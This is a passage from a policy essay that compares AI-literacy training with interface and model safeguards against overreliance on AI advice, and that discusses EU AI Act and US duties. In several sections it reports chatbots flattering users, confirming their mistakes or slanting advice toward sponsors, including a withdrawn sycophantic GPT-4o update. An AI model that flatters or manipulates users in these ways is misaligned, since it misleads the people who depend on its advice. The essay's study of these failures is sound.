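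The hospital also had compulsory annual security training, which is closer to what many employers buy for AI literacy. Employees who had completed it recently clicked about as often as those who had completed it many months earlier. This does not quite prove the course useless, because there was no untrained group for comparison, and a benefit that lasted all year without fading would produce the same pattern.

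Such a lasting benefit is unlikely, though. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security tests improved after training but returned to their earlier level within four or five months, and another study in which the gain disappeared after one month. They also describe two trials by Lain and colleagues. In the larger trial, with about 14,000 employees over 15 months, people who received training failed more often than those who didn't. In the other, which came later, training helped a little, but no more than emails warning of consequences for failing again. People seem to have benefited more from being reminded than from what they were taught, which fits the reading of LLMimic as a warning.

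### How far the comparison with phishing holds

The hospital study is valuable because it observed busy people at work who did not know when a test was coming. The AI experiments used paid volunteers who had just taken a lesson and had few other demands on their attention. Phishing training also looked more effective in laboratories, where volunteers sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material. An employer should therefore expect an AI course to achieve less in the office than LLMimic did online, particularly if staff can close the training window.

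Phishing is most comparable to manipulation by AI when the aim is fraud. A chatbot that poses as a bank serves the same purpose as a phishing email, and staff can defeat both by refusing to comply. Chatbot fraud may be harder to resist, because a chatbot can answer the recipient's doubts, unlike a fixed email. However, an employer can give an AI lesson to everyone, whereas the hospital's lessons reached only people who had already clicked.

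The comparison with phishing mostly fails for slanted AI answers. An employee can delete a phishing email from a stranger and lose nothing, but an AI purchasing assistant comes from her own employer, most of its answers are useful, and her job may require her to use it. She learns of her mistake at once when she clicks on a simulated phishing link, but she gets no such feedback from a slanted comparison of suppliers. Telling her to be suspicious doesn't give her anything specific to do.

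A course could teach her to list what she needs from a supplier, and how much each point matters, before she opens the assistant, and then to ask it about every supplier on the same points. The assistant would have less influence over which questions she asks, though the list would not reveal a slant in the facts it selects.

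## What design-side safeguards achieve

Changing the assistant or the workflow around it could protect the purchasing officer even if she never thinks to make a list. The provider could train the model not to favour a sponsor, and the interface could mark the sponsored supplier. Her employer could also have a colleague compare the suppliers separately before she signs.

A better model gives people less wrong or slanted advice, so it helps even those who accept all its advice. Most changes to the interface or workflow leave the advice unchanged and, like training, try to change what people do with it. Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes of overreliance similarly, into features of the model, features of the system around it, and the user's limits, such as short attention.

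### Training models to flatter less

Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so models learn to agree too often. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Giving such ratings less weight is one way to reduce sycophancy.

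The same researchers tested how less flattery affects users. They had 24 students, novices in machine learning, repair two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same notes on what the student had misunderstood, but one confirmed the misunderstandings and the other corrected them. Students spent about 47% of their working time overrelying on unhelpful advice with the flattering chatbot, compared with about 3% with the other. Their programs were also significantly better with the chatbot that corrected them.

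One chatbot gave better advice, but the students were no more careful when using it. They asked both chatbots mistaken questions about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree. Seventeen of the 24 did not notice the flattery, and on average the students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. Users who can't tell the difference are unlikely to switch to the better product on their own.

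The effect is probably exaggerated. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues instructed one chatbot to flatter students and another to correct them, without retraining the model. An ordinary product would fall somewhere between the two. A helper model with access to the solutions also identified the students' mistakes, whereas an office chatbot has no solutions to check against.

A provider that reduces flattery may lose customers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated themselves 13% more likely to use a model again for similar questions if it had flattered them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. Given a choice of response styles, most participants preferred the flattering one because it made them feel understood,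 not because its advice was better.

### Expressing doubt and declining to answer

A model can also warn the user, for example by writing that it isn't certain the policy contains a particular exclusion. This helps only if the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote that language models could not yet do this reliably and often sounded confident regardless.

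Abstention, in which a chatbot declines to answer, goes further by keeping some errors from reaching the user. Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 letters, ten of which contain an invented policy term, and a clerk sends four of those ten. If the chatbot declined to draft 15 of the letters, including six of the bad ones, the clerk would see only four bad drafts and, at the same rate, send one or two. But she would have to write 15 letters herself, nine of which the chatbot would have got right. She might also become less watchful, because invented terms would be rarer in the drafts she sees.

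*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examined how people react to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. Its 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, each time choosing an option before seeing the AI's message. One group received advice every time, while the other received none on two of the decisions. The researchers had told the second group that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, but they randomly chose which decisions got no advice. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

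| Participants | Accepted the final advice, AI always advised | Accepted the final advice, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially expert (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two kinds of user was statistically significant, though the small drop among non-experts could easily be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own opinion, so occasionally withholding it makes them more receptive.

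This experiment can't show whether abstention reduces overreliance, because all the advice in it was sound. But the abstentions carried no information about the quality of the remaining advice, and the self-rated experts still accepted more of it. If a tool abstained on the wrong questions, the same reaction could lead them to accept more errors.

### Making people think first

People who see an AI's answer straight away may only judge whether it looks reasonable. If they reach their own answer first, they will notice if the AI disagrees, which gives them a reason to check. Researchers call interfaces that make people think for themselves "cognitive forcing functions". Such interfaces may, for instance, ask for the user's decision before showing the AI's, or make the user wait for the AI's answer.

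The best-known test is in *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). It had 200 participants, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. They had to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by choosing an ingredient to replace and a substitute for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it with an ordinary explanation, and 48% of the time with the forcing designs.

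The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient in these cases from 8% to 27%. But people working without AI found it 49% of the time, so the designs recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the percentage of their decisions that were fully correct from 2% to 11%, while the rise for everyone else, from 3% to 6%, could have been chance.

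The idea has been harder to apply to longer AI output. In Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The assumption questions led to significantly less overreliance than the what-if questions, but no version differed significantly from having no questions.

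Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless recommend the assumption questions. Their statistical model is a reason for caution. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were lower with those questions than with no questions (odds ratio 0.45), although the raw average accuracy was higher with them.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested removing the AI's recommendation altogether. Its 290 participants judged whether a set of words contained a particular theme. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, while others used the AI only to explore the evidence. Those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present, and prior knowledge of such puzzles did not prevent this. Those who only explored the evidence needed about as much of it as people without AI, but they were not significantly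 more accurate or better at telling real themes from false ones.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three safeguards for language models in an experiment with 400 participants. The participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

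One group saw only the advice. A second saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer reminding them to verify it because the model might lack the full context. A third saw the advice with highlights on words the model had generated with low confidence. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out what the advice implied.

The table covers the logic questions and counts only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

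| Form of advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination, d' | Acceptance threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Withholding the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. They also seemed to reduce acceptance of right advice, but that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted (p = .04). This is weak evidence because it was one of twelve such comparisons, and the disclaimer had no significant effect on this ratio in the bean task.

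The bean task shows how a safeguard can make people reject good and bad advice alike. When the interface withheld the final number, the share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, and the share who moved towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%. Some people probably decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

Highlighting has a different weakness, which is that it can mark correct words and miss false ones. The interface marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability, but a probability can be low simply because several wordings would have fitted. A chatbot might give "exclusion" a low probability in a correct sentence because "exception" would also have fitted, then give a high probability to a false clause number. The participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how the system had calculated it.

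All four groups had to answer alone first, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge is a form of cognitive forcing. The experiment therefore measures what each safeguard adds to that step. The effects could differ in an office where the draft is already on the screen.

### Explanations and split-up advice

An explanation of an AI's advice should let the user check the reasoning, but it also makes the advice more convincing. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Written explanations increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant words did not. When the AI was wrong, the trained tutors made mistakes on 66% of items if they saw only its verdict and 75% if they also saw a written explanation. Neither kind of explanation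 significantly improved overall accuracy.

Other experiments have also been disappointing. Raees and Papangelis list measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, including explanations based on similar examples, explanations based on the features the AI used, and displays of the AI's uncertainty. Clickable sources may work somewhat better. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, they influence how much people trust an AI's answers, and unlike explanations, they give people something outside the answer to check.

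A system that combines several kinds of data could instead show a separate result for each. A claims tool, for example, might give one assessment based on photographs of the damage and another based on the repair invoice. If the two assessments conflicted, the clerk would know to look more closely.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 240 people judging whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw an overall recommendation, which was right 75% of the time. Some also saw two separate recommendations, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, some saw explanations, and some saw both.

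| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 56% | 0.31 | −0.31 | 61.8% |
| Split-up advice added | 72% | 64% | 0.24 | −0.47 | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 60% | 0.33 | −0.42 | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77% | 65% | 0.38 | −0.56 | 66.9% |

The d' and c values can be calculated from the published percentages. Discrimination (d') barely changed while the threshold (c) dropped, so people mostly followed the AI more often. Their decisions improved because the AI was usually right. Accepting every recommendation would have given a score of 75%, higher than any of the four groups scored.

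Showing people that the two assessments agreed raised their acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. Showing them that the assessments conflicted had almost no effect. The researchers had selected the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the overall advice was correct. People treated agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

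Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling users how much less reliable the advice is then. They cite earlier experiments in which showing how likely the AI was to be right helped people tell good advice from bad. In another study they describe, inconsistencies within an explanation made people reject wrong answers in particular. Users in those studies learned something about the individual answer, not only how the system had produced it.

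### Slanted suggestions

A slanted writing assistant is harder to guard against, and the warnings Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried did not stop it from shifting users' opinions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among 149 Indian and American participants, those shown a chart of the AI's supposed social values relied on the AI for an average of 20% less of their text.

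The chart changed how much AI text people used, but the researchers did not measure whether it protected users' opinions. Opinions can shift even when people accept none of the suggested words. Most of the suggestions were neutral towards the values on the chart, so people were probably rejecting harmless text. More targeted help looks more promising. For example, the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* pointed out manipulative tactics during the chat.

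### Second readers, planted errors and time to check

A second reader helps if she makes different mistakes from the first. If two clerks each independently miss 40% of the invented terms, only 16% get past both. If the second assumes that the first has checked, nearly 40% may still get through. This may be why the two-person crews that Skitka and colleagues studied did no better than individuals. An employer can make the readers more independent by hiding the first reader's verdict from the second, or by having one check the clauses and the other the amounts.

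The second reader could also be a language model. In the trials by Peh and colleagues, a model with the source document corrected every error in a draft, so an insurer could have software compare each letter with the policy before a clerk sees it. A model that rereads the draft without the policy is a weaker check because it may repeat the original mistake. Its approval might then reassure the clerk, just as agreement reassured the car buyers.

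The test letters that the insurer could mix into ordinary work are also a safeguard, because they make errors common enough to be worth looking for. Some airports similarly insert images of fake weapons among the real bags on baggage scanners. If a chatbot invents a term in one letter out of 20 and the insurer plants errors at the same rate, about one letter in ten will contain an error. Clerks would, however, spend extra time correcting the planted errors. No published trial seems to have tested this method with chatbots in ordinary office work.

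Each of these checks needs time, but time alone isn't enough. Mishra and colleagues made people look at each car for at least 20 seconds, and the participants still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. An employer that wants its clerks to use the time for checking has to tell them what to check and lower their targets to allow for it. If finding the cited clause takes two minutes, a clerk with 40 letters a day needs another 80 minutes.

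### What friction costs

Even modest safeguards slow people down. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people took six to seven seconds to judge an item with only an AI verdict and 10 to 13 seconds with an explanation. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence and 28.9 seconds when they received a recommendation. In the bean task, withholding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the time they spent on their first estimate.

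Highlighting can also lead people to reject good advice, a less visible harm. Suppose an office tool is right 90% of the time and people react to highlighting as they did on the logic questions. For every 100 decisions on which they initially disagree with the tool, they would reject right advice about 13 more times and accept wrong advice about two fewer times. Highlighting would then be worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That may be true of letters refusing a claim, but probably not of internal meeting notes.

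People also tend to dislike the designs that protect them. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants considered the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations. The more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. All three safeguards tested by Bo and colleagues made the advice seem less helpful. Conversely, participants in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues rated the combination of both question types as most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance.

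Users who dislike a tool may stop using it. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a study of radiologists in which two of three departments found AI advice so burdensome to evaluate that they disregarded it entirely. Office staff can instead paste the work into a personal chatbot that has no added checks. An employer that adds friction to its approved tool may therefore shift some of the risk to tools it can't monitor.

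Habituation could remove much of the benefit even if people keep using the tool. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer, as they do with alarms that go off too often. Their participants saw advice on only four questions, in a session that typically lasted under ten minutes, whereas a clerk would see the same disclaimer thousands of times a year. Showing the disclaimer only when an error is likely should slow habituation, but the system must be able to detect when its output is doubtful.

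### Design features that the law bans or requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems whose design is harmfully manipulative. Since February 2025, nobody may place such a system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. The ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's aim or only its effect, so a provider may be in breach even if it did not intend the harm.

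Because the ban requires significant harm, it excludes much everyday influence. It probably doesn't cover an AI purchasing assistant that steers an officer towards a slightly more expensive supplier, or a chatbot that praises a mediocre draft. It also doesn't specify what a provider must build instead.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty should prevent a company's chatbot from passing as a human adviser. It does much less to limit persuasion, given that labels did not make AI-written messages less persuasive in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. For high-risk systems, the provider's duty concerning automation bias will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

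California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think it was human, and have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not a person and that they should take a break. Operators must report to the state annually from July 2027, and people injured by a violation can sue for damages.

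SB 243 excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or a business's internal operations, so it rarely affects office tools. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Both laws rely largely on notices and crisis protocols and do not directly limit flattery. In a three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people who talked to a flattering AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. A reminder every three hours does not make the model flatter users less, and users may get used to the reminder.

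### Design and training on the same measures

The table below compares training with changes to the interface. Each figure is the difference between people with and without the measure, except the figure for practice on AI mistakes, which is the change from before the practice to after it. The changes in d' are approximate.

| Measure | Wrong output accepted (points) | Right output accepted (points) | Discrimination, d' |
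|---|---|---|---|
| Training: text about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | −7 | −18 | −0.4 |
| Training: two-hour workshop (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*) | −15 | −5 | +0.3 |
| Training: practice on AI mistakes (He and colleagues) | +3 | −8 | −0.3 |
| Design: disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | −12 | +5 | +0.4 |
| Design: highlighting (Bo and colleagues) | −18 | −14 | +0.1 |
| Design: withheld answer (Bo and colleagues) | −19 | −8 | +0.3 |
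| Design: split-up advice with explanations (Mishra and colleagues) | +8 | +10 | +0.1 |

These figures can't support a ranking. The tasks and the AI's error rates differed, the workshop figures are about suggested prompts rather than answers, and some researchers counted only cases where people had first disagreed with the AI. Most of the changes in how well people told correct output from incorrect output could be due to chance. The figures do suggest that interface changes have the same main weakness as training, because both often change how readily people accept AI output without making them much better at judging it.

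The trade-off looks somewhat better for the interface changes. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the Estonian text would do more good than harm only if accepting wrong advice were about 22 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. The figure is about seven for highlighting and four for withholding the answer. The disclaimer had no such trade-off on the logic questions. These ratios are rough because they depend on changes in the acceptance of right advice that were not statistically significant in the experiment by Bo and colleagues.

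Interface changes also reach everyone who uses the tool, whereas staff can leave training unfinished, as they usually did in the hospital phishing trial. The tool can show a disclaimer or withhold an answer whenever someone asks for advice. Withholding the answer affects even users who would ignore a disclaimer.

Design's advantage over training looks larger for manipulation. The LLMimic tutorial by Fan and colleagues reduced the share of people persuaded by about a fifth. Orchinik and Rand's written warning cut attitude change by about half, and the labels in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cut it by almost four-fifths. The studies used different chatbots and topics, so the comparison is only suggestive. The warning is also hard to classify as training or design, because an employer could put the same few sentences in a course or above the chat window.

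The table excludes changes to the model because they alter how much wrong advice people receive. These changes may well offer the largest gains. *Invisible Saboteurs* found a difference between 47% and 3% of working time, which is larger than any effect in the table, but it studied only 24 students and used an artificial contrast. An employer can't retrain a commercial model, but it can choose between products and, in many of them, write standing instructions for the chatbot to correct mistaken assumptions.

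Very few experiments seem to have randomly assigned people to both training and design conditions. In one of those that come close, Benk and Miller gave all their participants ten practice puzzles with feedback before the test. Discrimination improved from practice to test in every group, and the AI's design did not significantly affect it. This might mean that practice matters more than the interface, but no group went without practice, and the later puzzles may have been easier.

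A proper test needs four groups of clerks, one given a course, one a tool that highlights doubtful passages, one both and one neither. The insurer could then count the right and wrong drafts that each group accepts. The combination could achieve more than either part alone. Bo and colleagues suspect that people would make better use of highlighting if they were trained to read it. If only the trained clerks benefited from the highlighting, the insurer would need to pay for both.

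## Who should carry the burden: the user, the employer or the provider

Experiments have not settled whether lawmakers should rely more on trained users or on safer tools, so the choice depends partly on who can prevent which errors and who should bear the consequences of the rest. Under current EU law, employers must support their staff's AI literacy, and from December 2027 at the earliest, providers of high-risk systems must help the people overseeing those systems stay aware of automation bias. Neither rule places a duty on individual users, although they are often the first to be blamed for a mistake.

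### The argument for a duty on employers

The argument for making deployers train their staff has three premises:

1. Some harm comes from what users do not know.
2. Training can supply that knowledge.
3. The employer knows the task and the staff better than anyone else does.

If all three are true, the employer should do the training.

Many people who let AI errors through already knew enough to catch them. Richard Rollo, the Delaware lawyer who filed a brief with false citations, had led AI training at his firm. The duty can still be defended if some harm comes from ignorance, as when a clerk doesn't know that a chatbot can invent a policy term. But teaching people more about AI will not help much if they skip checks because they have no time.

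Training may also supply knowledge without changing what people do. The Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's mistakes still accepted nearly half of its wrong answers. But people seem to do better when they learn a specific check, such as finding the clause that a refusal letter cites. This supports short lessons about particular tasks more than general courses about AI.

An employer may know the task well but know very little about the tool. A bakery owner, for example, cannot easily find out how often a chatbot gets allergens wrong, and the provider may change the model without her noticing. She is still the right person to instruct her staff, because the provider does not know her recipes, but she can do it properly only if the provider tells her how the tool fails.

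Employers that ought to train their staff might not need a law to make them do it. In a position paper on the Commission's original plan, BDA (2026), the German employers' federation, called for deleting Article 4 entirely and promoting skills through non-legislative EU initiatives. It expected mere encouragement to "hardly be felt in practice". Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* likewise expected the plan to leave employers without a real obligation, but criticised it for removing "a concrete legal hook" that workers and unions could use to demand training.

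The employers' position is most convincing where a firm bears the losses from its own mistakes. It is less convincing when an insurer's clerk tells a customer not to repair a leaking roof, because the customer bears the damage and has no say in how the insurer trains its clerks.

### The argument for a duty on providers

The rival argument also has three premises:

1. Defaults, meaning how a tool behaves unless someone changes it, shape behaviour more than instruction does.
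2. Only the provider controls the defaults.
3. One change by the provider reaches every user.

On this argument, the provider should bear the main duty.

The evidence does not yet show that defaults shape behaviour more than instruction does. Changes to the interface, like training, often made people reject right advice as well as wrong, and researchers have rarely compared interface changes with training in one experiment. But a default also affects people who skipped the training, and a model that makes fewer errors protects even users who check nothing. The case for defaults over instruction is therefore stronger for changes to the model than for on-screen warnings.

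Employers also control more than the argument implies. Judge Wingate required his staff to print every case they cited, which he could do without a software company's help, and an insurer can write standing instructions for its chatbot. But neither can retrain the model. If a chatbot flatters users because of how it was trained, an employer can discourage the flattery or buy another product, but only the provider can remove the cause.

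When a provider changes a tool for everyone, a mistake can harm every user, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did in 2025. But OpenAI could withdraw the update centrally, whereas nobody can recall a bad training course from thousands of offices. A harder problem is that one setting, such as highlighting doubtful words, will not suit every task. The provider could set a cautious default and let employers relax it, but employers would then need to understand the tool well enough to know when that is safe.

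Legal exemptions can also prevent a provider's duty from reaching everyone. *AI Omnibus*, a critique by the civil-society organisation ECNL, predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems to market before December 2027 to benefit from the exemption for systems already on sale. This is a good objection to the exemption, but not a reason to shift the duty to employers, who cannot redesign the systems they buy.

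The two arguments are compatible, because an employer can have a duty to train users even if the provider has the larger duty to make the tool safe. But they conflict when the employer and the provider have both made some effort, an error still gets through, and a court or regulator has to decide whose effort fell short.

### Automation bias has causes on both sides

Laux and Ruschemeier examine this conflict for automation bias. The AI Act places the awareness duty on the provider, but psychologists have linked the bias to the interface and also to tiredness, personality, accountability, training, workload, task difficulty and the social environment. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but it cannot stop an employer from giving a recruiter 300 applications at the end of a long shift.

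Laux and Ruschemeier suggest closing part of this gap through Article 26(2), which requires deployers to choose suitable overseers. They reason that legislators thought automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, so the "necessary" training and support under Article 26(2) should include measures against it, as far as the deployer controls the causes. They call this reading plausible, but no court can confirm it until the articles apply.

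Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that providers may treat the duty as a mere notification requirement, which a sentence in the manual would satisfy. They think this is not enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so an authority should ask whether the measure worked. That standard is better but much harder to enforce. A single decision rarely proves bias, and repeating an oversight process as an experiment would probably be too expensive. They therefore expect authorities to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers were told about the bias and check time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions.

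An example from Langer and colleagues shows why an overseer's decisions alone prove little about automation bias. The provider of a hiring tool states that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below that threshold. The overseer may reasonably consider this fair, since picking one more woman would make the rates equal. Her approval of the list would therefore not prove automation bias.

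Laux and Ruschemeier propose a technical standard that draws on current research. It could include a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists, which providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up to date. The standard could even require a test of each oversight arrangement, though Laux and Ruschemeier expect little willingness to accept the cost.

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo writes that the European standards bodies are still working on the standards. She adds that these must cover fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one may be close to meaningless in another. A checklist could still cover workload in all of these fields. But research has not yet identified a reliable remedy, so a standard requiring organisations to test their own arrangements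 would have a firmer basis than one prescribing a particular warning.

Such tests would have to count how often people reject correct advice. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider worried about automation bias has an incentive to make users too suspicious. The employer would then bear the consequences of the extra mistakes, and an applicant whom the tool had rightly recommended might be turned down.

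### Oversight as an excuse

A duty to train people can do harm if it makes a bad system look acceptable. Ben Green makes this case against human oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which reviews 41 policy documents. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the protection these rules promise, because they judge algorithms' output poorly and often override it in harmful ways. As a result, he argues, the rules give governments a false sense of security and shift blame from those who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

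Green describes a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief. The chief said facial recognition had not failed, yet admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen to buy the system. Green concludes that if officials do not trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, they should improve it or stop using it.

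A literacy programme could provide the same kind of cover if an organisation answered every complaint about a tool by pointing to its trained staff. But Green's pessimism about human checking applies less well to some office work. He argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, but it is not true of checking a legal citation, which a clerk can look up in minutes. His argument is strongest where people have nothing to check the output against.

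*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who takes the blame after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for technology she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking that would probably have stopped the car. Press coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who was looking down before the crash and faced possible manslaughter charges. She may well have been careless, but her job was to watch a system that rarely required intervention and take over immediately when it did, which people do badly.

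Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known, and that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction. The technicians probably escaped blame because investigators had found the cause before the press looked for a culprit.

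Rollo was not in a moral crumple zone, because he could have opened the decision he cited. A recruiter with one afternoon to get through 300 applications would be much closer to one. If her employer had told her in a course to review every score critically, the training record could make her look more to blame, even though she never had time to review them that way.

### What the unions want

European trade unions have argued against shifting responsibility to workers, mostly without opposing training. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), gives the hypothetical example of a trained forklift driver whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system itself was at fault.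 Ståhl and Romani want those who design, manufacture and deploy such technology to be accountable, rather than workers.

In a statement, industriAll Europe, which represents industrial unions, asks for enforceable training rights and a right for workers to challenge and overturn automated decisions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour, opposed making AI literacy a mere recommendation because operators without competence would find human oversight much harder. These positions are consistent, since workers can want to understand a tool without wanting responsibility for its design.

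The unions object to using training as a substitute for safer systems. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) supports them, reporting that many governments would rather train people to cope with AI than impose protective rules on the systems. The July 2026 amendment fits this description only partly, because it delayed the high-risk rules but also weakened the literacy duty. Workers therefore lost some protection from both.

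### Why keep a literacy duty at all

At least four reasons for keeping the AI literacy duty do not depend on whether training helps people spot errors. If it does little to help, a critic could propose dropping the duty and spending the money on better tools, but those reasons would still apply.

A worker who understands an AI tool can refuse to use it for tasks it does badly. For example, a recruiter who knows that a chatbot may rank the same CVs differently if asked again can decline to rank applicants with it. She can do this without finding an error in any particular ranking, but she needs the authority to refuse, which a training course cannot give her.

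Providers also depend on users to report faults they did not find in testing. If a claims tool starts misreading a new type of invoice, the clerks will probably see it first. They will report the fault only if they recognise a pattern and know whom to tell, and both are easy to teach.

Workers also have a stake in AI literacy because employers increasingly use AI to manage them. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 survey of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger EU companies, in which 42% said they used AI or algorithmic management and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. Staff who understand these systems are better placed to contest a score or bargain over a target. Article 4 helps them only indirectly, because employees scored by a system are "affected persons", and it does not require employers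 to teach them.

Common training materials may not serve this interest well. *AI Literacy: An Exercise in Power-Knowledge* (2026) examined four literacy frameworks, including one from the US Department of Labor and one from UNESCO, and found that all of them focused on using tools, judging output and behaving responsibly. None substantively covered people's role in governing AI. The paper attributes such gaps to the interests of the institutions that write curricula, which it says are typically the ones that build AI systems. That explanation fits the paper's own examples poorly, since they come from public bodies and a university.

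Finally, people use tools for purposes nobody planned. A company may buy a chatbot for advertising copy, and a manager may paste in CVs and ask whom to interview. The provider cannot design a safeguard for every such use, but a manager with some training may realise that she has turned a writing aid into a recruitment tool. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can also take on the provider's duties.

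### What a combined rule could say

These reasons suggest that the two duties make each other more useful. A provider's list of known failures helps only if someone reads it, and a lesson about checking clauses works better if the tool links to them. Aloisi and De Stefano similarly want employers to remain responsible when a vendor supplies the software, and vendors to remain accountable when it is flawed.

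The duties complement each other only up to a point. If a better model reduced invented terms from one letter in 20 to one in 2,000, a clerk who spent two minutes checking each letter would work for about 67 hours for each invented term she found. Her employer should then spend less on teaching her to check and more on finding out quickly when the error rate rises.

A combined rule could give each party duties that match what it controls:

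| Party | What it would have to do | What it would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Test how often users accept right and wrong output, set defaults accordingly, publish known failures and keep usable logs | Faults in the model or interface that it knew about or should have found |
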